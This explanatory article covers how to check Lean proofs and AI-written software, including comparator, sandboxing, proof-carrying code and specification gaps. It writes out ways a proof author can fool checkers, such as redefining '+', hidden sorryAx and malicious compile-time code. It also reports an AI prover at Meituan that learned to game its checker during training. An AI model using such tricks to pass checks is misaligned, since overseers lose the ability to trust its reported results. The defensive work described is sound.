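This theorem states that `IsEven n` holds exactly when n leaves remainder 0 after division by 2. The theorem would be false for the version with the 4, because 2 leaves remainder 0 but isn't a multiple of 4. A proof of equivalence covers every number, not just a few examples, and the kernel checks it. But as with separately written kernels, two people can make the same mistake. If both forget that ℕ includes 0, their versions of Fermat's Last Theorem will be equivalent and false.

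Reviewed libraries spread the effort of checking definitions over many theorems. Once experts have checked a definition in Mathlib, nobody who uses it needs to check it again, and people who use it in their own proofs are likely to notice if it behaves oddly. Rute wants the same for whole statements, with "challenge files" that state open problems using only Mathlib, so that everyone agrees on the statement before anyone submits a proof. However, Mathlib does not yet have all the definitions this requires. In December 2025, Formal Conjectures still had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that Mathlib lacked. Errors also get into curated collections, as the mislabelled problem of Green's shows.

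Another approach is to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original, which *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls a round trip. Bastounis and colleagues correctly object that the return translation may be unfaithful too, but the check is still useful for short statements. A back-translation of `FermatOrdered` would include the condition that c is the smallest number, and most mathematicians would notice it. The check is weaker when a statement relies on definitions, because an AI system may translate `IsEven` as "is even" just from its name. Replacing the names with meaningless ones first would force it to read the definitions.

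AI reviewers could in principle read the thousands of lines that people won't. Meta's project relied mainly on other AI systems to check its translations for faithfulness, and if McCarthy is right, every statement they approved in one book was faulty. But when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two doubtful passages in the Navier–Stokes paper, it found the discrepancy and located it in the Lean code in a little over three minutes each time. They had told it which passage worried them, so this was easier than searching the whole proof.

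Neither case measures how often a good reviewer misses an error, which is the figure a reader needs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and a reviewer catches 90 of those and passes all the correct ones. Then 10 of the 910 statements that pass are wrong, so the error rate falls from one in 10 to about one in 90. But this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the translator's. If both are copies of the same model, a phrase that misled the translator may well mislead the reviewer too.

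## How should a proof be checked when its author may be cheating?

The Lean Language Reference gives different advice for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes or use buggy tactics, but its author is trying to prove the theorem. A malicious proof contains code designed to mislead the reader, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. The manual classifies any unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious.

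Most AI-written proofs are ordinary attempts to prove something, but the recipient has to choose precautions without knowing how the file was produced. A trick can also get into a proof without anyone intending it. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, explains that an AI prover can find a flaw in the checker by trying millions of things at random, and that training then teaches it to use the flaw again.

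Under the manual's definition, an AI-written proof would no longer count as malicious if someone reviewed its code. Nobody can review the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so it counts as malicious, and Kevin Buzzard was right to put it in a sandbox.

### Compiling a proof runs its author's code

Lean runs an author's tactics while it compiles the file, and unless restricted, they can change the user's other files. Mario Carneiro points out in the same discussion that an author can also put a program in an `initialize` block, which runs even earlier, as soon as another file imports the one containing it. Rute adds that just opening a Lean file in an editor can run the author's code, and recalls the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000.

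The damage can be hard to notice. Niels Voss describes a program, perhaps disguised as a tool for repairing Lean, that alters the user's copy so that it always accepts certain proofs. After that, no check on that computer can be trusted.

For extreme cases, Voss suggests compiling the files and running the tactics on an untrusted computer, then checking the finished proof on a trusted one. A sandbox provides a similar separation on one machine. Lean 4.35.0 introduced `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox. According to de Moura, users can turn the sandbox off with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.

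### From check marks to replay

Lean's manual describes four checks, each stronger than the one before. The weakest is to look for the blue double check mark that the editor shows beside a finished theorem. The mark means that Lean elaborated the statement and the kernel accepted its proof, given everything the file imports. This catches unfinished proofs, a `sorry` in the theorem's own proof, and honest bugs in tactics, but the reader still has to trust whoever wrote the imported files. The mark is also only part of the editor's display, and Trail of Bits got it to appear beside a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

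The second check is `#print axioms`, which reveals a `sorry` in any lemma the proof uses and any axiom the author has added. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran this check on AI-written solutions to 659 university competition problems. One model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, produced proofs that compiled and didn't contain the word `sorry` but depended on `sorryAx`. When the model wrote whole proofs directly, the check removed 4 apparent successes at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128 attempts. When a search program guided the model, the check removed 11 and 19. A different model solved 26 problems with the same search program at 32 attempts, so 11 false successes could seriously distort a ranking. Vamshi and Yang don't claim that the search program caused the difference.

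The third check runs the proof through Lean's kernel again, using a tool called lean4checker that reads the theorems from the `.olean` files where Lean stores its compiled results. This exposes a program that added a theorem to the project without having the kernel check it. It also catches some accidental bugs, such as errors in how Lean handles several proofs at once. But lean4checker doesn't test whether the `.olean` files are well formed, so an attacker could build one with invalid memory addresses.

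A cheating author can get past all three checks without any such technical attack. This is a variation on an example of Rute's:

```lean
local instance timesAsPlus : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem strange_sum : 2 + 3 = 6 := rfl
```

The first line makes `+` mean multiplication for the rest of the file. The kernel therefore receives the statement that 2 times 3 is 6 and correctly accepts it. The proof uses no extra axioms, and replaying it changes nothing. Lean displays the theorem as `2 + 3 = 6`. Most readers would notice the trick in a file this short, but probably not if the first line were thousands of lines above the theorem.

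### SafeVerify and comparator

To catch this trick, a tool has to compare the author's theorem with a statement that the author didn't control. Two volunteers had already built such tools when Rute raised the problem in May 2025. Rob Lewis had written an autograder, and a programmer who goes by GasStationManager had written SafeVerify. SafeVerify takes a reference file and a submission, replays the submission through the kernel, and checks that it contains the same theorems as the reference file and uses only the standard axioms.

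Carneiro thought SafeVerify looked good but pointed out that it didn't check anything the submission imported, so an author could put malicious code or an invalid theorem in a second file. This didn't matter for GasStationManager's own website, which accepted only single files. Rute wanted Lean's developers to maintain an official tool and to treat any failure in it as seriously as a kernel bug.

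Comparator is that official tool and the fourth check in the manual. Lean's developers built it with feedback from the organizers of the AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI. The manual recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious, along with the option `--paranoid`, which checks the proof with several separately written kernels.

### A worked example

Suppose somebody offers a reward for a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first write a challenge file, `Challenge.lean`, which contains the statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof:

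```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, n = 2 * m

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

A stranger sends back `Solution.lean`, which repeats the definition and the statement and replaces the `sorry` with the three-line proof shown earlier.

The person offering the reward also writes a short settings file that names the theorem and the permitted axioms:

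```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["even_plus_even"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* then compiles both files in a sandbox, where the author's code can read the whole disk but can write to little besides the project's build folder. It exports both results as plain data, and none of the author's code runs after that. Comparator confirms that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both exports, searches the proof for axioms that aren't on the list, and gives the solution to the kernel. It never loads the solution's `.olean` files into its own memory, so it avoids lean4checker's weakness.

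The stranger's solution passes. The table lists some ways to cheat and, for each, the first of the four checks that would expose it, assuming the author uses only that trick.

| What the author does | First check to expose it |
|---|---|
| Leaves a `sorry` in the proof of `even_plus_even` | Blue check mark |
| Leaves a `sorry` in a lemma the proof uses | Axiom report |
| Declares the axiom `all_even` | Axiom report |
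| Adds the theorem with a program that bypasses the kernel | Replay |
| Drops the 2 from `IsEven` | Comparator |
| Makes `+` mean multiplication | Comparator |
| Has a program rewrite `Challenge.lean` during compilation | Comparator, thanks to the sandbox |
| Exploits a bug in the official kernel | Comparator with `--paranoid`, unless the other kernels fail too |
| Takes advantage of a mistake in `Challenge.lean` | None |

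A pass still depends on Lean's logic, comparator's own code and the sandbox. According to comparator's documentation, users should start the program with an extra command because its sandboxing tool, landrun, has a vulnerability that only a later version of Linux will fix.

The last row of the table is probably the most common problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems for AI provers, where the supplied statements serve as the challenge file. Automated tools reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 were confirmed mechanically. These included false statements with counterexamples, theorems with hypotheses that nothing satisfies, and unsound axioms. Correcting parts of the collections showed that some provers' scores had been too high and others too low.

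A challenge can also be too open. Suppose it asks for a decision on whether the twin prime conjecture is true, and `TwinPrimes` is its formal statement:

```lean
def Answer : Prop := sorry

theorem settled : TwinPrimes ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The organizer expects people to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`. But a solver could define `Answer` as `TwinPrimes` and then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, because the solver was free to choose the definition. Comparator's documentation gives a similar example with the Riemann Hypothesis and advises always having a person or another program review solutions of this kind.

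### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post in Xena is for people who read that a theorem is correct because somebody checked it in Lean. He gives them four questions to ask about the code, particularly if an AI system wrote it. As a procedure, they look like this:

1. **Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary words?** Read the statement and its definitions as plain text, without opening the files in a Lean editor.
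2. **Does the code compile?** Compile it in a sandbox, on a machine with enough memory.
3. **Does the proof use only the stated axioms?** For a stranger's proof, get the answer from comparator instead of from the author's files.
4. **Does a second kernel agree?** Use a current version.

It makes sense to read the statement first, because otherwise the reader may spend hours compiling a proof of the wrong theorem. Once somebody has written a correct challenge file, the reader can use Comparator to answer the other three questions. For very large projects, Buzzard suggests that a friend with a powerful machine could do the compiling, which is sensible, though the reader then has to trust the friend.

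Artificial Wasteland, the small AI-written site whose axiom lists changed between Lean versions, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. Reading the statements on the site's pages turned up thirteen that went beyond what the files proved. Nobody was trying to fool the site, though, and a second kernel would matter more against a deliberate cheat.

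### What gets in the way

In December 2025 Rute asked Lean users whether anyone was using comparator, and guessed that nobody was. The replies in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) mostly support his guess. Boris Alexeev, who had been using AI on many Erdős problems, checked proofs by hand or with a home-made script he called "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said the team behind the AI prover Seed-Prover hadn't used comparator or SafeVerify either. They looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and compared the final theorem with the original.

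Alexeev had good reason to hesitate, because Comparator's documentation assumes that the user has never compiled the solution, since compiling it could have run code that changed the challenge file. But people who develop a proof with an AI system compile it constantly. Rute proposed keeping the challenge file somewhere the solution can't reach, such as an online repository, and ideally running the final check on a fresh machine.

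Rute also thought comparator was well worth running even on a machine that had already compiled the solution, because the remaining attack was too sophisticated for the AI systems of the time and for nearly all Lean users. That was reasonable advice in 2025, but AI systems found several kernel bugs the next summer, so it is less safe to assume that they couldn't carry out such an attack. For an important result, using a fresh machine is worth the small extra effort.

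Comparator was also hard to install. Landrun runs only on Linux, and Rute called the requirement "quite onerous". James Hanson spent an evening trying to run a tiny example and succeeded only after going back to an earlier version of Lean. The developers then began releasing matching versions of the tools. By late 2026 comparator could be run with a single command, `lake comparator`, and Lean came with the additional kernels.

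Users also have to keep those kernels up to date, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. De Moura reports that the online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default and that Lean's developers track changes to nanoda every day. People who run their own copy have to update it themselves.

A full replay, which checks everything from the beginning, takes time. In the discussion that led to comparator, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, said that a full replay suits a high-profile result but not a training loop, where an AI model produces huge numbers of proof attempts. At the official kernel's speed, replaying Mathlib for each of 1,000 attempts would take more than three weeks on one processor. Rute thought that a checker could avoid most of this work by reusing results for trusted libraries, as long as the model could not change the stored copies.

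### Do AI systems cheat at proofs?

Companies often train AI provers by reinforcement learning. The model writes many proofs, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones. Suppose the model can honestly solve 300 of 1,000 problems, but a trick that fools the checker works on all 1,000. Using the trick earns more than three times as much reward, so once the model finds it, training will make the model use it more often. GasStationManager concluded from this in 2025 that a model with enough attempts will probably find any flaw the checker has.

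This happened at the Chinese company Meituan. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that their model's success rate rose suddenly around step 80 of training. They found that their program checked whether each file compiled and whether the target theorem was unchanged, but let the model edit everything else in the file. The model had learned to make worthless proofs look valid through these edits. They wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80.

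They then tested both versions of the model on the same 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that passed | Model that learned to cheat | Model trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and the unchanged-theorem check | 999 | 702 |
| All of these and the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

The old checks accepted 999 proofs from the cheating model, but the stricter check rejected 713 (71%) of them. The cheating model also produced far fewer valid proofs than the repaired one, so the trick had replaced real work. The repaired model still cheated sometimes, even though it had trained with the stricter check, which rejected 203 (29%) of its 702 remaining proofs. The check looks for suspicious components in the source code, so it might miss a trick that nobody has thought of.

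By contrast, as of December 2026 Breitner had never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unasked, only publicity stunts where people made an agent look sneaky. He was discussing the kernel and its checkers, and nobody seems to have reported an AI system attacking those unasked. The invalid DeepSeek proofs relied on a bug in an ordinary tactic, so they would be a counterexample if his remark covered every part of Lean and every kind of AI model.

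The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Meituan's model exploited a weak check that a company had built around Lean, and a model can find such a weakness by trying random variations. The kernel bugs of 2026 required carefully constructed input, which a model is much less likely to produce by accident. However, AI systems have found such bugs when asked to, so they are able to, and training gives them an incentive. Companies may also have seen unpublished cases. Rute points out that if a model discovered how to switch off Lean's checking altogether, its training would quickly collapse, and its developers wouldn't release it.

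### The bet on a proof that fools the experts

Max and Thomas have bet on whether there will be a public case of a flawed AI-written proof passing comparator and surviving 48 hours of expert discussion. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

Max, who has worked in security and formal methods, wonders whether OpenAI searched deliberately for all the kernel bugs it reported, or whether some turned up because a model was cheating in training. De Moura describes a deliberate search for at least the first batch. Max also points out that AI agents have recently broken out of sandboxes and attackers elsewhere have exploited even the physics of memory chips.

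Thomas thinks a cheating model has few places to hide its trick. Code that changes how Lean reads a file has to use a few distinctive commands, so people can find it, often with a simple text search. A proof that exploits a kernel bug has to pass through comparator's export file, which contains only data. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every definition without running any of the attacker's code.

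Thomas seems to have the stronger case on kernel bugs, because a definition that exploits one has to appear in the file and usually looks odd once people know to look for it. He admits to having thought less about wrong statements, which also count under the bet. These seem the likelier way for Max to win, because a subtly wrong definition in a trusted challenge file needs no suspicious commands, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof. Max and Thomas agree that a win for Max would signal serious misalignment in an AI model, but a wrong definition might just as easily be an honest mistake by the person who wrote the challenge.

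## Does the arrangement work for software written by AI?

Someone who accepts a program from a stranger has the same problem as someone who accepts a proof, but also risks harm from running it. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a solution called proof-carrying code. The stranger attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

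### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the idea on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application needs. (The "kernel" in their title is the core of an operating system, not a proof checker.) Filters run fastest inside that core, where a faulty or hostile one could overwrite anything in memory. The method has five steps:

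1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a visiting program may read and write.
2. The program's author calculates a logical formula from its instructions. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The receiving computer calculates the formula again, from the program it actually received, and checks the proof against it.
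5. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Necula and Lee illustrate the policy with a table in which each user has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. A visiting program receives the address of its user's entry in register `r0`. It may read both words, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. This program copies the tag into the data word when the policy allows it:

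```
LDQ r1, 0(r0)    ; load the tag into r1
BEQ r1, 1        ; if r1 is zero, skip one instruction
STQ r1, 8(r0)    ; write r1 to the data word
RET              ; stop
```

The calculation starts from the last line, `RET`, which requires nothing. The `STQ` line requires permission to write to the data word. The `BEQ` line skips that write when `r1` is zero, so the requirement becomes "if `r1` is not zero, the program may write to the data word". The `LDQ` line requires permission to read the tag and puts the tag in `r1`. The formula for the whole program is therefore "the program may read the tag, and if the tag is not zero, it may write to the data word". The policy grants exactly these permissions, so the proof is very short. Without the `BEQ` line, the formula would require permission to write to the data word even when the tag is zero. The policy doesn't grant that, so the author could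 not prove the formula.

If an attacker alters the program in transit, the formula changes too, and the attached proof will normally no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is also safe. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula contrasts this with digital signatures, which show who produced a program but give weaker protection, because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. With proof-carrying code, the receiving computer's owner has to trust only the safety policy and a simple checker. Necula separated trust from authorship in this way almost thirty years before de Moura described the same separation for mathematics.

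Checking the proof for each packet filter took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than ones that Necula and Lee had made safe by three other methods. But the filters contained no loops, which made their proofs easy to generate automatically. For a program with a loop, somebody has to supply an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats, and no program can find a suitable one in every case. Necula and Lee called the automation of proof generation "one of the most serious obstacles" to using their method widely.

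Language models can now write such proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker. The kernel bugs of 2026 show that this was too optimistic when whoever submits the proof is trying to cheat. But people still need some assurance other than code review that their programs are correct because, as Gavran points out, they understand those programs less well when they let AI agents write them.

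### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and wants a proof in place of a code review. Somebody at the company writes this specification in Lean:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

It requires that for every input `xs`, each number in the output is no larger than any number after it. The AI system sends back a routine and a proof:

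```lean
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_sorts : Sorts lazySort :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

`lazySort` ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the kernel correctly accepts the theorem. The company made the same kind of mistake as a mathematician who misstates a conjecture.

The obvious repairs don't quite work. If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, the routine can return a list of zeros. If it also requires the same numbers to appear in both lists, the routine can turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2]. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, for which Lean's library has the word `Perm`:

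```lean
def ReallySorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`lazySort` fails this specification on the input [3], because an empty list is not a rearrangement of [3]. Every list of numbers has exactly one sorted rearrangement, so `ReallySorts` determines the output completely.

A useless routine can satisfy `Sorts`, so a reviewer given a proof of it still has to read the code. With a proof of `ReallySorts`, the reviewer reads its two conditions and the library's definitions of `Pairwise` and `Perm`, and can skip the routine, even if it is 5,000 lines of heavily optimized code. The company can keep `ReallySorts` in a trusted file and let comparator check the submission against it.

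That is enough only if the company cares about nothing but the output. A routine that tries every rearrangement until it finds a sorted one also satisfies `ReallySorts`. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion per second the routine might need 77 years. If the company sorts hotel bookings by date instead of plain numbers, it also has to decide how to order two bookings on the same day. Adding conditions can close both gaps, but somebody has to think of them, and each one gives the reviewer more to read.

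### Proofs for 123 libraries

Programmers usually look for crashes by testing. A fuzz test runs software on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and records any that make it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had turned many of these tests into theorems. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

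The proofs cover 239 of the fuzz tests' entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that on any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

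Using existing tests was a clever way to get specifications. People had already decided, for reasons unrelated to the proofs, what each test should exercise and what counted as failure. That left less room to choose a specification that made Claude's job easy, as could have happened with `Sorts`.

The theorems leave out a good deal:

- **Wrong answers.** A library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle without crashing could still satisfy its theorem.
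- **Other uses of the library.** The theorems cover only the functions that the 239 test programs call, in the way those programs call them.
- **Several threads.** Each test program does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory.
- **Most people's computers.** The proofs are about programs for RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of Linux. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different version of the standard C library, as Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes.

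Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, and a proof about patched code gives no assurance to people still running the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude could not prove. Proof checking is meant to spare outsiders from having to take the company's word, but they can recheck only the proofs that Anthropic publishes, not any it holds back.

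### How this compares with seL4

seL4, a small operating system kernel, is the usual benchmark for how much work it takes to verify software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of C, and about 435 lines of verified C per person-year. At that rate, few organizations could afford to verify their software.

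A few weeks for 123 libraries is a dramatic improvement, but dividing one figure by the other would be misleading because the seL4 team proved more. They proved that the C code does what a detailed specification requires in every situation, which implies that it never crashes in the ways the model covers, and a great deal else. Claude's theorems for the libraries are mostly about not crashing.

On the other hand, Claude's proofs start from machine code, while the original seL4 proof started from the C source and assumed the compiler was correct. This is probably part of why Claude's proofs are so long. They average about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof.

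Google DeepMind has since tried to prove more than the absence of crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that the company's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the figure at about 6.5 million lines and explains that the proofs cover a test program for two-person conversations, not Signal's whole library. Someone told only that "Signal is verified" would probably think the proofs covered more than this.

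### Can AI write the specification as well?

CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programming in Lean, gives a model a task described in ordinary language. The model has to write a formal specification, then a program, then a proof that the program meets the specification. To score the specification, CLEVER requires a proof that it is equivalent to a reference version hidden from the model.

According to a ScienceToStartup summary last updated in May 2026, Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems, and CLEVER's own scoring also accepted 81.3%. The summary also describes success rates on the whole task as high. These figures are half a year old, so current models may well do better.

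The two percentages differ partly because specifications are hard to mark. A correct one can fail CLEVER's test because the model couldn't prove the equivalence or because the reference version has a mistake, while "arguably valid" is a matter of judgement. Even if the 98.8% figure is right, about one specification in 80 is wrong. At that rate, a program with 400 functions, each with its own specification, would have about five wrong ones, and their proofs would all pass. The benchmark's problems are also short exercises, far simpler than most commercial software.

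In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated real cryptographic programs from the language Rust into Lean and used AI systems to help prove theorems about them, though people were still needed. One function sets the step size for each round of a cryptographic check by returning the smallest of two or three limits. In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about this function: its result never exceeds the maximum step size, and it never exceeds the distance left to go.

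A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems. This is the same gap as in the sorting example, though Klaus and colleagues correctly describe the bounds only as necessary. The theorem about the remaining distance also covers only one of the function's two modes. A complete specification would require the result to equal the smallest of the limits, and here it would be hardly any longer.

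Aleph reportedly solves 99.4% of PutnamBench, a collection of university mathematics competition problems. In the Rust project, however, people still chose the specifications, the loop invariants and the mathematical concepts. Klaus and colleagues warn that their sample is small and expect AI systems to take over more of this work.

The translation into Lean can hide mistakes too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had the model Opus 5.5 rewrite one of Anthropic's software packages in formal languages. It produced 16 fixes for bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the package is correct, because the proofs are about the model's formal version of the code. If the AI system quietly corrects an error while translating, as GPT-6 Astra did with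 the wrong factorization, the proof about the formal version will be valid even though the real program still has the bug.

### What 105 million tests found in lean-zip

Zlib is a widely used format for compressing data. In early 2026 ten AI agents, working without supervision, wrote a Lean program called lean-zip that implements it, along with proofs that the implementation is correct. One of the main theorems is that for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it gives back the original.

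That April, the programmer kirancodes tried to break lean-zip, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. All theorems and documentation were first removed so that the tester, a Claude agent, wouldn't give up when it learned that the code had proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 runs in total, and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known attacks against zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two faults outside what the proofs cover.

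One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and this code used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several billion gigabytes, and the program would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file.

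The other was the error in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. When a program asks for space for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The sum has to fit in 64 bits, so it starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number possible, then

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which the computer stores as 23. The runtime sets aside 23 bytes, and the program then copies in as much of the file as there is, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

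These two faults show different limits of the guarantee. The archive code lacked a specification, for example that the program never reserves more memory than the file justifies. An attempt to prove that would have failed and exposed the bug. But no theorem about lean-zip's source code could have caught the runtime error, because all such theorems assume that the runtime works. To catch it, someone would have to verify the runtime itself or, as Claude did for the 123 libraries, prove theorems about the finished machine code.

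The clean result for the proven code is impressive, but it is partly due to the Lean language rather than to the theorems. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output, so the result doesn't mainly confirm the theorem about compressing and decompressing. That theorem would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged, though lean-zip has other proofs about the format. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the absence of memory errors to Lean's type system and its rules for recursion. A lean-zip without any proofs might have passed many of the same tests.

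Testing also leaves far more inputs unchecked than a proof does. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs, so 105 million runs could cover at most 2.5% of them. A theorem covers every input up to a gigabyte, but only for the property it states. The two methods complement each other, because fuzzers run the real program, including the parts that nobody thought to specify. kirancodes recalls a similar outcome in an earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations.

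### Why programs are harder than theorems

A program relies on hardware every time it runs, whereas a theorem relies on it only while someone is checking the proof, and anyone who suspects a faulty processor can repeat the check on another one. A guarantee about software therefore depends on the processor, the operating system and, if the proof is about source code, the compiler.

Proofs about machine code remove the compiler from this list, but they need an accurate mathematical model of the processor. In October 2026 the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published what Leip believes is the first machine-checked proof about the complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program that includes the standard library glibc. A simple function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library that Anthropic and Theorem used, and 316 in the glibc version that ran on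 Zellic's machine. The theorem assumes that the program runs on one particular model of processor, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins. Leip lists these conditions, and readers have to compare them with their own computers before relying on the result.

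A model can also leave out something that an attacker can use. Necula and Lee ignored the processor's timing and its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. That was sensible in 1996, since a complete model would have been too complicated to trust. But in 2018 researchers at Google showed that these details can leak secrets. In one version of the Spectre attack, they used a small program, much like a packet filter, that Linux had checked and accepted as safe. They worked out the contents of protected memory from how long certain operations took, even though the program followed the rules, as written, about which memory it could read.

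Specifications also change. Fermat's Last Theorem has had the same statement since the seventeenth century, but a company may change its software's requirements every week. According to a talk published by Lean (2026), minor changes to code broke the proofs when de Moura's earlier tool, Z3, was used to verify whole programs. AI systems can now repair proofs with little effort, but somebody still has to reread the specification whenever it changes. A long specification that changes often may get little more attention than the code would have.

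In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says people used to assume that researchers who announced a verified compiler or operating system hadn't proved something trivial, because the work was difficult and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other experts also reviewed these systems and built on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than those experts can review. Keles proposes that people stop calling software "verified" and instead name the properties proved and everything the proof assumes.

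Some software has only a few properties worth proving. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify precisely what an engine should do, but they have no formula for a comfortable seat. An AI system could prove that every button in a booking app responds without crashing, but the company would still have to watch people use the app to find out whether they can book a room.

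## What can it do for AI work that has no formal specification?

A company that builds self-driving delivery vehicles might use one AI system to write software, plan staff rotas, calculate safe speeds and recommend experiments. The company can check some of these jobs more fully than others without trusting the system.

### A program, a rota, a braking distance and an experiment

Suppose the AI system writes a routine that sorts parcels by number, with a formal proof that the routine meets the earlier specification `ReallySorts`. The company can check this proof with comparator instead of trusting the system.

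The system also reports that no rota for Monday can satisfy four rules about two technicians, Ann and Bo:

1. Ann or Bo works.
2. If Ann works, Bo works.
3. If Bo works, Ann works.
4. Ann and Bo don't both work.

If the system had found a rota, anyone could check it against the rules. To show that none exists, it can supply a certificate, which is extra information that lets people check the result without repeating the search. By rules 1 and 2, Bo works, whether or not Ann does. This contradicts rules 3 and 4, which together imply that Bo doesn't work, so no rota is possible.

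Logic solvers are programs that look for ways to satisfy such rules. They can write certificates of this kind, called unsatisfiability proofs. With 300 technicians there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible rotas, and the certificate might have millions of lines, yet a small program can still confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. But if somebody typed rule 3 incorrectly, the proof would apply to the wrong set of rules.

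The system claims that a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second can stop within 12 metres. It assumes that the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds and then reduce the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. The vehicle travels at most 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres before braking and 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. A kernel could check a proof of this. But the brakes might be only half as strong on a wet road. The vehicle would then need 22 metres and could hit something, even though the theorem would still be true.

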